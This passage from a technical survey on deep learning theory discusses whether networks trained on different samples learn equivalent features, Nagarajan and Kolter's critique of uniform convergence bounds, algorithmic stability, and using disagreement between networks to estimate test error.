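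Many authors use "identifiability" for a stronger property than linear equivalence between two networks' features. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) defines it as a simple relation between the learned features and the true latent variables behind the data. If two networks recover the same latent variables up to an invertible linear map, their features are linearly equivalent. The converse is false, because two networks can have linearly equivalent features that do not match the latent variables.

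### Why nearly identical outputs are not enough

Networks trained on different finite samples never have exactly the same outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks whose outputs are close in Kullback–Leibler divergence can still have features that are far from equivalent.

The proof above uses logarithms of probability ratios, which can differ greatly between two networks for labels that barely affect the divergence. Suppose that, for a picture of a dog, one network gives probabilities of 0.999 for dog, 0.0009 for cat and 0.0001 for ship, and the other gives 0.999, 0.0001 and 0.0009. The divergence is only 0.0018, but the log ratio of cat to ship is 2.2 in the first network and −2.2 in the second, so the two networks place the dog's features very differently relative to cats and ships.

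Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction. They start with a network whose features form one cluster for each label. They then make a second network by moving each cluster, together with its output weight vector, to a different position. Every input stays close to the weight vector of its own label, but the clusters have new neighbours. As they lengthen all the output weight vectors, the probability of the most likely label approaches one in both networks, so the divergence goes to zero, while the features don't change.

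In the simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the two sets of features never exceeded 0.001. The same construction gives pairs of networks with arbitrarily small training loss but unrelated features.

They also found rearranged clusters in two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with only two features in the last layer. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The networks performed similarly, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their outputs were not nearly identical, with a divergence of about 1.1.

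A small distance does guarantee similar features if the distance is defined more strictly. Nielsen and colleagues put log probabilities on a common scale and measure how much their differences vary over inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, their dissimilarity score for the features is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of features. Unrelated features score about 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two features and about 0.001 for 512. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

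On small synthetic tasks, wider networks had a smaller distance and more similar features. These networks differed only in their seeds, so the experiment does not show how the distance shrinks as the training sample grows.

### Extending the argument to earlier layers

The theorem for identical outputs covers only the last hidden layer. Earlier layers can vary more because later layers can undo a change, as in the rotated linear network.

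Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, limit that freedom by restricting the later layers. Suppose that these layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If L is zero, small distances between features equal the corresponding distances between outputs. Two networks with the same outputs then have features with the same geometry, which can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. For positive L, the theorem bounds the remaining mismatch by

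c · √(2L + L²) · D,

where c and D do not depend on L. The square root makes the bound sensitive to small distortions. It is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, before multiplying by the constants.

This assumption suits autoencoders better than classifiers. An autoencoder must reproduce the differences between its inputs, whereas a classifier maps many different images to almost the same output. Under neural collapse, the later layers shrink the distances between images of the same class nearly to zero, so L becomes very large and the bound becomes useless. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to test in practice.

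In small MNIST autoencoders, where the activation function gave some control over L, a smaller L led to better alignment. The experiments also compared larger networks trained twice on the same data. For two Pythia language models with 160 million parameters, the best linear map left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the feature space, compared with 22% for reordering the neurons alone. For a pair of ResNet-18 classifiers, the figures were 17.5% and 38%. The linear maps reduce the error, but it remains well above the zero that the theorem for identical outputs predicts.

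### How stochastic gradient descent can select one solution

Training may also favour some solutions among the many that compute the same function. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove this for deep linear networks. They approximate stochastic gradient descent as minimising the loss plus a small penalty on the squared length of the gradient for single examples.

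A network with one weight per layer illustrates the effect. Let the output be w₂w₁x, and suppose that the best product of the two weights is 4. The loss is the same for the weights 1 and 4 as for 2 and 2. If r is the remaining error on an example, the squared gradient is

4r²x²(w₁² + w₂²).

The last factor is 17 for the weights 1 and 4, but 8 for the weights 2 and 2. The penalty therefore selects 2 and 2, or −2 and −2, so the hidden feature becomes 2x or −2x in every run.

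For weight matrices, the penalty fixes each layer's features up to rotation and scale. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the inner products between examples' features are then the same in any two layers, up to a constant factor, even in networks of different width and depth. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports this alignment between every pair of layers in two deep linear networks trained on randomly transformed MNIST images.

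The proof requires noise in the labels. Without noise, r is zero at the best product, so the penalty is zero for every pair of weights with that product and doesn't distinguish between them. Ziyin and Chuang also note that the result fails if the remaining error depends on the input, as it usually does when a network fits a complicated target imperfectly.

In this theorem, "different data" means only that the two networks are trained on the same examples with the same labels, after a separate invertible linear transformation of the inputs for each network. Independent samples would generally give slightly different best-fitting functions, and the theorem doesn't bound how much that difference affects the features. Extending the result to nonlinear networks also remains open.

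### Contraction and perturbation during training

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, study what happens when one example is removed from the training sample. They train one network on all n examples and another, from the same initial weights, on all but example i. Let Δᵢ be the second network's loss on example i minus the first network's, and let Δ be the average of Δᵢ over all i. Suppose that, on average, more data lowers the population loss and doesn't lower the training loss, and that the expected generalisation gap is never negative. Then the expected value of Δ lies between the expected gaps for n and n − 1 examples.

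For gradient descent in continuous time, they derive the equation

dΔ/dt = −c(t)·Δ + e(t), with Δ = 0 at the start.

The derivation adds and subtracts one term, as the telescoping decomposition did. The perturbation e(t), which drives the runs apart, compares the gradients with and without example i at the same weights. Its average equals the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by n − 1. The other term compares the two networks as they follow the gradient of the n − 1 examples they share. Dividing this term by Δ gives the contraction factor c(t), which brings the losses closer together when it is positive.

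With constant factors, the solution is

Δ(t) = (e/c)·(1 − exp(−ct)).

For c = 0.5 and e = 0.01, Δ levels off at 0.02. Without contraction, it would grow by 0.01 per unit of time and reach 0.1 by t = 10.

In linear regression with p inputs and n examples, both large, Yang and Chaudhari calculate the factors exactly. When p/n is below 1, they approach positive constants, and Δ approaches

s²·γ(2 − γ) / (2(1 − γ)), with γ = p/n,

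where s² is the variance of the label noise. This is 0.75·s² for γ = 0.5 and 4.95·s² for γ = 0.9. The increase comes from weak contraction, since c falls from 0.33 to 0.018. At γ = 1, contraction fades so quickly that Δ grows without limit.

In a simpler example, different samples lead to exactly the same predictor. Suppose the population consists of two equally likely, perpendicular inputs, each with a fixed label. A linear model trained from zero weights learns the same function from every sample that contains both inputs, whatever their proportions. The probability that a sample of 20 examples misses one of the inputs is about one in 500,000, so the expected gap is tiny.

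#### Measurements

The equation is an identity for any differentiable loss, because c(t) is defined by dividing by Δ. It explains a small gap only if the contraction factor is positive and large enough. Yang and Chaudhari measured this factor in a fully connected network that classified MNIST digits as even or odd. They trained on 50,000 images and repeated the run 100 times, leaving out a different set of 100 images each time. The contraction factor was positive during most of training, and both factors declined over time.

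They also express Δ as rᵀKr, where r contains the network's initial errors on the training examples and K is what they call the "effective Gram matrix". K combines gradients from the whole training run and has a row for each pair of example and output, whereas the feature Gram matrix FFᵀ has a row for each neuron. For fully connected networks, the table compares Δ and the estimate from K with the gap in cross-entropy loss, which can exceed 1.

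| Two-class task | n | True gap | Measured Δ | Estimate from K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| MNIST, random labels | 2,000 | 1.372 | 1.441 | 0.501 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.751 | 0.794 | 0.695 |

Δ tracks the gap well in all four cases. The estimate from K is good for the true MNIST labels but almost two thirds too low for random labels. Yang and Chaudhari attribute the small gap with true labels partly to where r lies relative to K's eigenvectors. The eigenvectors with the smallest 5% of eigenvalues captured 87% of r with true labels and 8% with random ones. The 8% figure is less reliable because it depends on the same numerical approximation of K that underestimated the gap.

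#### From losses to features

None of these measurements compares features. The paired runs also start from the same weights and share at least 99% of their examples. To get from one sample to an independent one, we would have to replace all n examples. Even if each replacement changed the network by only about 1/n, the changes could add up to a large difference.

In Yang and Chaudhari's analysis, training quickly removes differences between the two networks' weights in directions where the loss curves steeply, but differences in flat directions persist and accumulate. In the MNIST experiment, the weight difference lay increasingly along flat directions as training went on. Two runs can therefore reach similar losses while their weights, and possibly their hidden features, remain different.

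## Whether equivalent features explain generalisation

Equivalent features might explain generalisation in two ways. One argument concerns a single network:

1. The features a trained network computes on the population match those it computes on its training sample.
2. On the training sample, these features occupy few directions.
3. So the network's generalisation gap is small.

The conclusion follows from the premises by Li and Xu's Theorem 6, but the number of active directions must be very small. Each active direction adds at least 0.69·(dₗ + dₗ₋₁) to the Riemannian Dimension, or about 710 for a 512-by-512 weight matrix. With 50,000 examples and one active direction, the one-shot bound is already about 12 percentage points before constants, whereas the gaps in Li and Xu's MNIST experiments were about 2 points.

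### Does the condition explain the match?

Subspace isomorphism is a precise form of premise 1, so it can't explain why the premise is true. FFᵀ is a sum over training examples, and the premise is that this sum stays roughly right on new data, which is already a claim about generalisation, though for squared features instead of losses. Using the premise to explain generalisation isn't circular, because a network can satisfy it and still misclassify most inputs. But training used S to choose the features, so one still has to explain why their strength on S should carry over to the population. According to Li and Xu, the last step towards a fully computable bound is to "prove or assume an isomorphism", and so far they have assumed it.

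They reply that the match is needed only to compute a bound from the training sample alone, and that Theorem 5 bounds the gap without assuming any match. This is a good reply for explanation, since an explanation may rely on facts that the training sample doesn't reveal. However, Theorem 5 guarantees a small gap only if the mixed matrix FFᵀ + nΣ has few strong directions, and the theorem doesn't prove that it does. Li and Xu measured compression only in FFᵀ, so without premise 1 or measurements on held-out inputs, there is no evidence that the mixed matrix is compressed too.

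### What random labels rule out

Zhang and colleagues trained a fully connected network on random labels. It fitted all 50,000 images but had a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points. The properties it shares with a network trained on true labels, such as architecture, training procedure and perfect training accuracy, therefore can't explain small gaps on their own.

Features can be among these shared properties. Suppose a network's hidden layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. With enough neurons, the network can fit any labels. Its features depend on the inputs and the random seed but not on the labels, so FFᵀ and nΣ are the same whether it is trained on true or random labels. At any given resolution, premises 1 and 2 are equally true of both trained networks, but the networks' generalisation gaps can be very different.

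Li and Xu's dimension differs between these two networks only if their output weights differ in size. An explanation of generalisation must therefore include how the output layer uses the features, as well as how many directions the features occupy.

When all layers train, the features can depend on the labels, so the dimension might separate true from random labels more clearly. Li and Xu report no experiment with random labels. Ignoring constants and the other terms, their bound allows a 90-point gap with 50,000 examples only if the dimension is at least about 40,000, and the 48-point gap with true labels only if it is at least about 11,000. The dimensions they measured in other networks, between 2.6 and 64 million, are far above both values.

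### Nagarajan and Kolter's case against uniform convergence

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) questions uniform convergence, the method behind most generalisation bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training when the correct class's score was at least 10 above every other score for 99% of the training images. As the number of training examples n increased, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Two prominent norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but raise the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better when each update used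 more examples.

Li and Xu's bound is less sensitive to such growth because norms enter through logarithms. If the amplification factor M and n both grow tenfold, each direction already counted adds another 2.3 to the effective dimension, while the increase in n alone reduces the bound by a factor of about 3.2. The bound can therefore still fall as n grows if few new directions become active.

Nagarajan and Kolter list five requirements for a bound that explains generalisation. Li and Xu's experiments cover only some of them:

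| Requirement | Li and Xu's bound |
|---|---|
| Small, ideally below 1 | Between 7 and 33, before constants |
| Depends on width and depth as the gap does | Mostly for depth in ResNets, not for width on MNIST |
| Applies to the network that training produced | Yes, if the amplification limits are valid |
| Rises with the share of random labels | Not tested |
| Falls with sample size as fast as the gap | Not tested |

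#### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter also construct an example in which every uniform convergence bound must be close to 1, although the generalisation gap is close to zero. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, and a noise part. The label y is 1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The noise is a Gaussian vector with D coordinates of variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and adds y times x for each training example x. Its weights are then 2nu on the signal part and, on the noise part, the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

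A classification is correct if y times the output is positive. For D = 1,000n, the contributions are:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | y times output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier is right on all training examples and wrong on only about 4 in 100,000 new ones. Let S⁻ be the training sample S with the sign of every noise vector reversed. The classifier gets every example in S⁻ wrong, even though S⁻ has the same distribution as S because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

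A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of samples, but these must be the same samples for all classifiers. S⁻ is bad only for the classifier trained on S, so excluding every classifier's bad sample would exclude nearly all samples. If δ is 5%, the bound must still hold on both S and S⁻ for at least 90% of draws. It must therefore be at least as large as the gap between the classifier's error of 1 on S⁻ and its population error near 0. This remains true even if the class is restricted to classifiers that the training procedure produces, all of which have tiny population errors.

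Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. They trained it to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell like 1/√n. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points. The effect disappeared when the outer sphere had radius 2, so it depends on the task.

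The result is consistent with the classical theorem that a class of binary classifiers is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, because learnability requires success under every distribution. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

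#### Does a separate complexity for each network escape?

Li and Xu present their pointwise bounds as a departure from uniform convergence and cite Nagarajan and Kolter as one reason for it. But Nagarajan and Kolter argue that a bound with a different value for each network also fails, because the value for the classifier trained on S must hold on nearly all samples, usually including S⁻.

This argument has a gap when applied to Theorem 5, whose right-hand side depends on the sample as well as the network. The bound could be small on S and large on S⁻, but in the linear example it has the same value on both. The features in that example are the inputs, and reversing the noise multiplies FFᵀ on each side by a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s, which leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. The reversal doesn't change Σ, so the mixed matrix also keeps its eigenvalues.

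Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof requires a two-sided bound. Theorem 5 is one-sided, but it implies a two-sided bound. As stated, it limits only how far the population loss exceeds the sample loss, whereas on S⁻ the sample loss is larger. But the theorem holds for every loss between 0 and 1 with sensitivity β, so it also holds for 1 minus the loss, with the same right-hand side. This second version limits how far the sample loss exceeds the population loss.

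With a loss that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as y times the output rises from 0 to 1, the classifier's loss is 1 on S⁻ and below 0.002 on the population. So with high probability, Theorem 5's bound for this classifier is above 0.99, while the classifier's gap is below 0.002. A direct calculation also gives a large bound. The inputs have more than 1,000n coordinates, so a single active direction makes the dimension divided by n at least about 690.

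A complexity specific to each network is therefore still open to the objection unless it differs between S and S⁻, and in this example the feature spectrum is the same for both. The case of the spheres is less clear, because moving the points changes the hidden features and may change their spectrum.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary networks. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that gradient descent finds decision boundaries that are simple overall but have small fluctuations specific to the training sample. They leave open whether uniform convergence works with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which Li and Xu used. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of Nagarajan and Kolter's paper called the unregularised construction "a bit of a 'straw man'". The reviewer later raised the score, accepting that networks often generalise without regularisation, but still asked for more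 discussion of it.

### From agreement between networks to generalisation

The other argument compares networks trained on different samples:

1. Networks trained on different samples learn the same features.
2. Features that don't depend on the sample belong to the population.
3. So networks that use these features generalise.

Evidence for premise 1 is strong for denoiser outputs but limited for hidden layers. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio found that networks trained on true labels learned more similar features than networks trained on random labels, but the networks were trained on the same images.

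Features can also agree for reasons that premise 2 does not cover. For example, two networks with the same frozen random layer have identical features whatever samples they are trained on, because the random seed determines those features. If both networks fit random labels, their features still agree perfectly, but each has a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points.

The argument holds for the generalisation gap if the whole predictor, including its output weights, is the same for every sample. The predictor is then effectively fixed in advance, so its expected gap is zero. Its population loss can still be high, as in the earlier example of a layer that outputs the same vector for every input.

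### Algorithmic stability

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. Stability measures how much the result of training changes when the training sample changes slightly, and it gives an exact formula for the expected generalisation gap.

Let S contain the examples z₁, …, zₙ, and let z′ be a fresh example from the same population. Write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the sample in which z′ replaces zᵢ, and ℓ(S, z) for the loss on z of the network trained on S. The expected population loss is the average of ℓ(S, z′), because z′ played no part in training on S. Now exchange the names of zᵢ and z′. Both are independent draws from the same population, so the exchange doesn't change the average:

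E ℓ(S, z′) = E ℓ(S⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ).

The expected training loss is the average of E ℓ(S, zᵢ) over i. Subtracting it gives

expected gap = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ ℓ(S⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ) − ℓ(S, zᵢ) ].

The expected generalisation gap therefore equals the expected increase in loss on a training example when another example replaces it. Yang and Chaudhari study removing the example instead of replacing it, and show under further assumptions that the corresponding increase lies between two expected gaps.

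For example, suppose the predictor is the average of n training labels with variance 1, and the loss is squared error. The expected loss on a label is 1 − 1/n if the average includes it and 1 + 1/n if another label has replaced it, so the expected gap is 2/n, or 0.02 for n = 100. A network that memorises a sample with random labels has zero error on zᵢ when trained on it and about 90% error otherwise, so the formula correctly gives a gap of about 90 percentage points.

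This formula restates the gap without explaining why it is small. An explanation must identify what about training limits the change in loss. The NeurIPS reviewer quoted above considered it a major question whether the assumptions and constants in existing stability proofs are reasonable for deep networks.

#### Similar losses, not similar features

The formula contains only losses. To see how features enter, let one network have features f and output weights w, and let the retrained network have f′ and w′. Their outputs differ by

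w·f − w′·f′ = w·(f − f′) + (w − w′)·f′.

Similar features make the first term small but do not reduce the second. In the frozen network, the first term is zero and the change in output weights accounts for the entire gap.

Stable losses don't require similar features either. In the earlier example of two redundant cues, a network can classify every input correctly from shape alone or colour alone. Suppose replacing one training example makes the network switch from shape to colour. The feature changes, but the classification error on the replaced example is zero before and after, so the change contributes nothing to the generalisation gap.

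The weights can differ even more than the features. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, two classifiers trained on independent samples share the signal part of their weights but have unrelated noise parts, so the cosine between their weight vectors is about 0.11. The noise has little effect on new inputs, however, and the two classifiers' outputs on those inputs have a correlation of about 0.94 for D = 1,000n.

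#### A shared shortcut

Networks can also agree with each other and all do badly on a new population. Suppose that colour predicts the label perfectly in the training population and every network learns to use only colour. The networks all agree and have zero error on that population. If colour is unrelated to the label in a new population with two equally common classes, they still agree but are wrong half the time. The stability formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that training and new examples come from the same distribution. Agreement across training samples shows at most that a feature belongs to the population they were drawn from.

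### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that disagreement between networks can predict their test error. They trained two networks to zero training error on independent samples and counted how often their predictions differed on new inputs. If each network has test error ε, the disagreement rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 2ε, but they found that it was close to ε.

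Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) that this nearly holds even when two networks are trained on the same sample. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The calibration error in the last column is defined below.

| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
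|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

These results give little support to the idea that networks generalise because different samples lead them to the same predictions. The networks' predictions differ from each other about as often as they differ from the true labels. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the examples also produces nearly as much disagreement as changing the data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's thesis, presents disagreement as a way to predict generalisation rather than explain it.

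#### The calibration assumption

Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals test error, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all networks that training could produce is calibrated. The ensemble is calibrated if, among the inputs that a share q of the networks assign to a class, a share q belong to that class.

For example, take the pictures that 80% of the networks label "cat" and 20% label "dog". Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such a picture with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these pictures show cats, on which a random network is wrong 20% of the time. The other 20% show dogs, on which it is wrong 80% of the time. The average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

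Without perfect calibration, the difference between average disagreement and average test error is at most the calibration error, which adds up the mismatches between the networks' shares and the true frequencies over all classes and values of q. In the table, the calibration error is three to four times the actual difference. The theorem also does not explain why a single pair of networks usually comes so close to the average.

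The networks that share a colour shortcut are miscalibrated when the population changes. They all predict the same class for each input, but it is correct only half the time, so disagreement is zero and the error is 50%. Jiang and colleagues tested real distribution shifts on PACS, a collection of photos, art, cartoons and sketches. For pretrained networks, disagreement approximately equalled error except in the shifts from photos to cartoons, photos to sketches, and sketches to photos.

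Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. It is appealing because it needs no labels, but checking calibration on new data requires them, and with labels one can measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a preprint of the note.

Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and examined subsets of images on which the networks increasingly disagreed. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, both on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest where the networks are least reliable. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, a closer relation than the calibration theorem can explain.

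Stability gives a related equality that does not require calibration. If training always reaches zero error, the network trained on S classifies zᵢ correctly, so the network trained on S⁽ⁱ⁾ is wrong on zᵢ exactly when the two networks disagree there. The expected gap in classification error therefore equals the expected disagreement on the replaced example. On fresh inputs, neither network has been trained on the label, so their disagreement gives the error only under a further assumption such as calibration.
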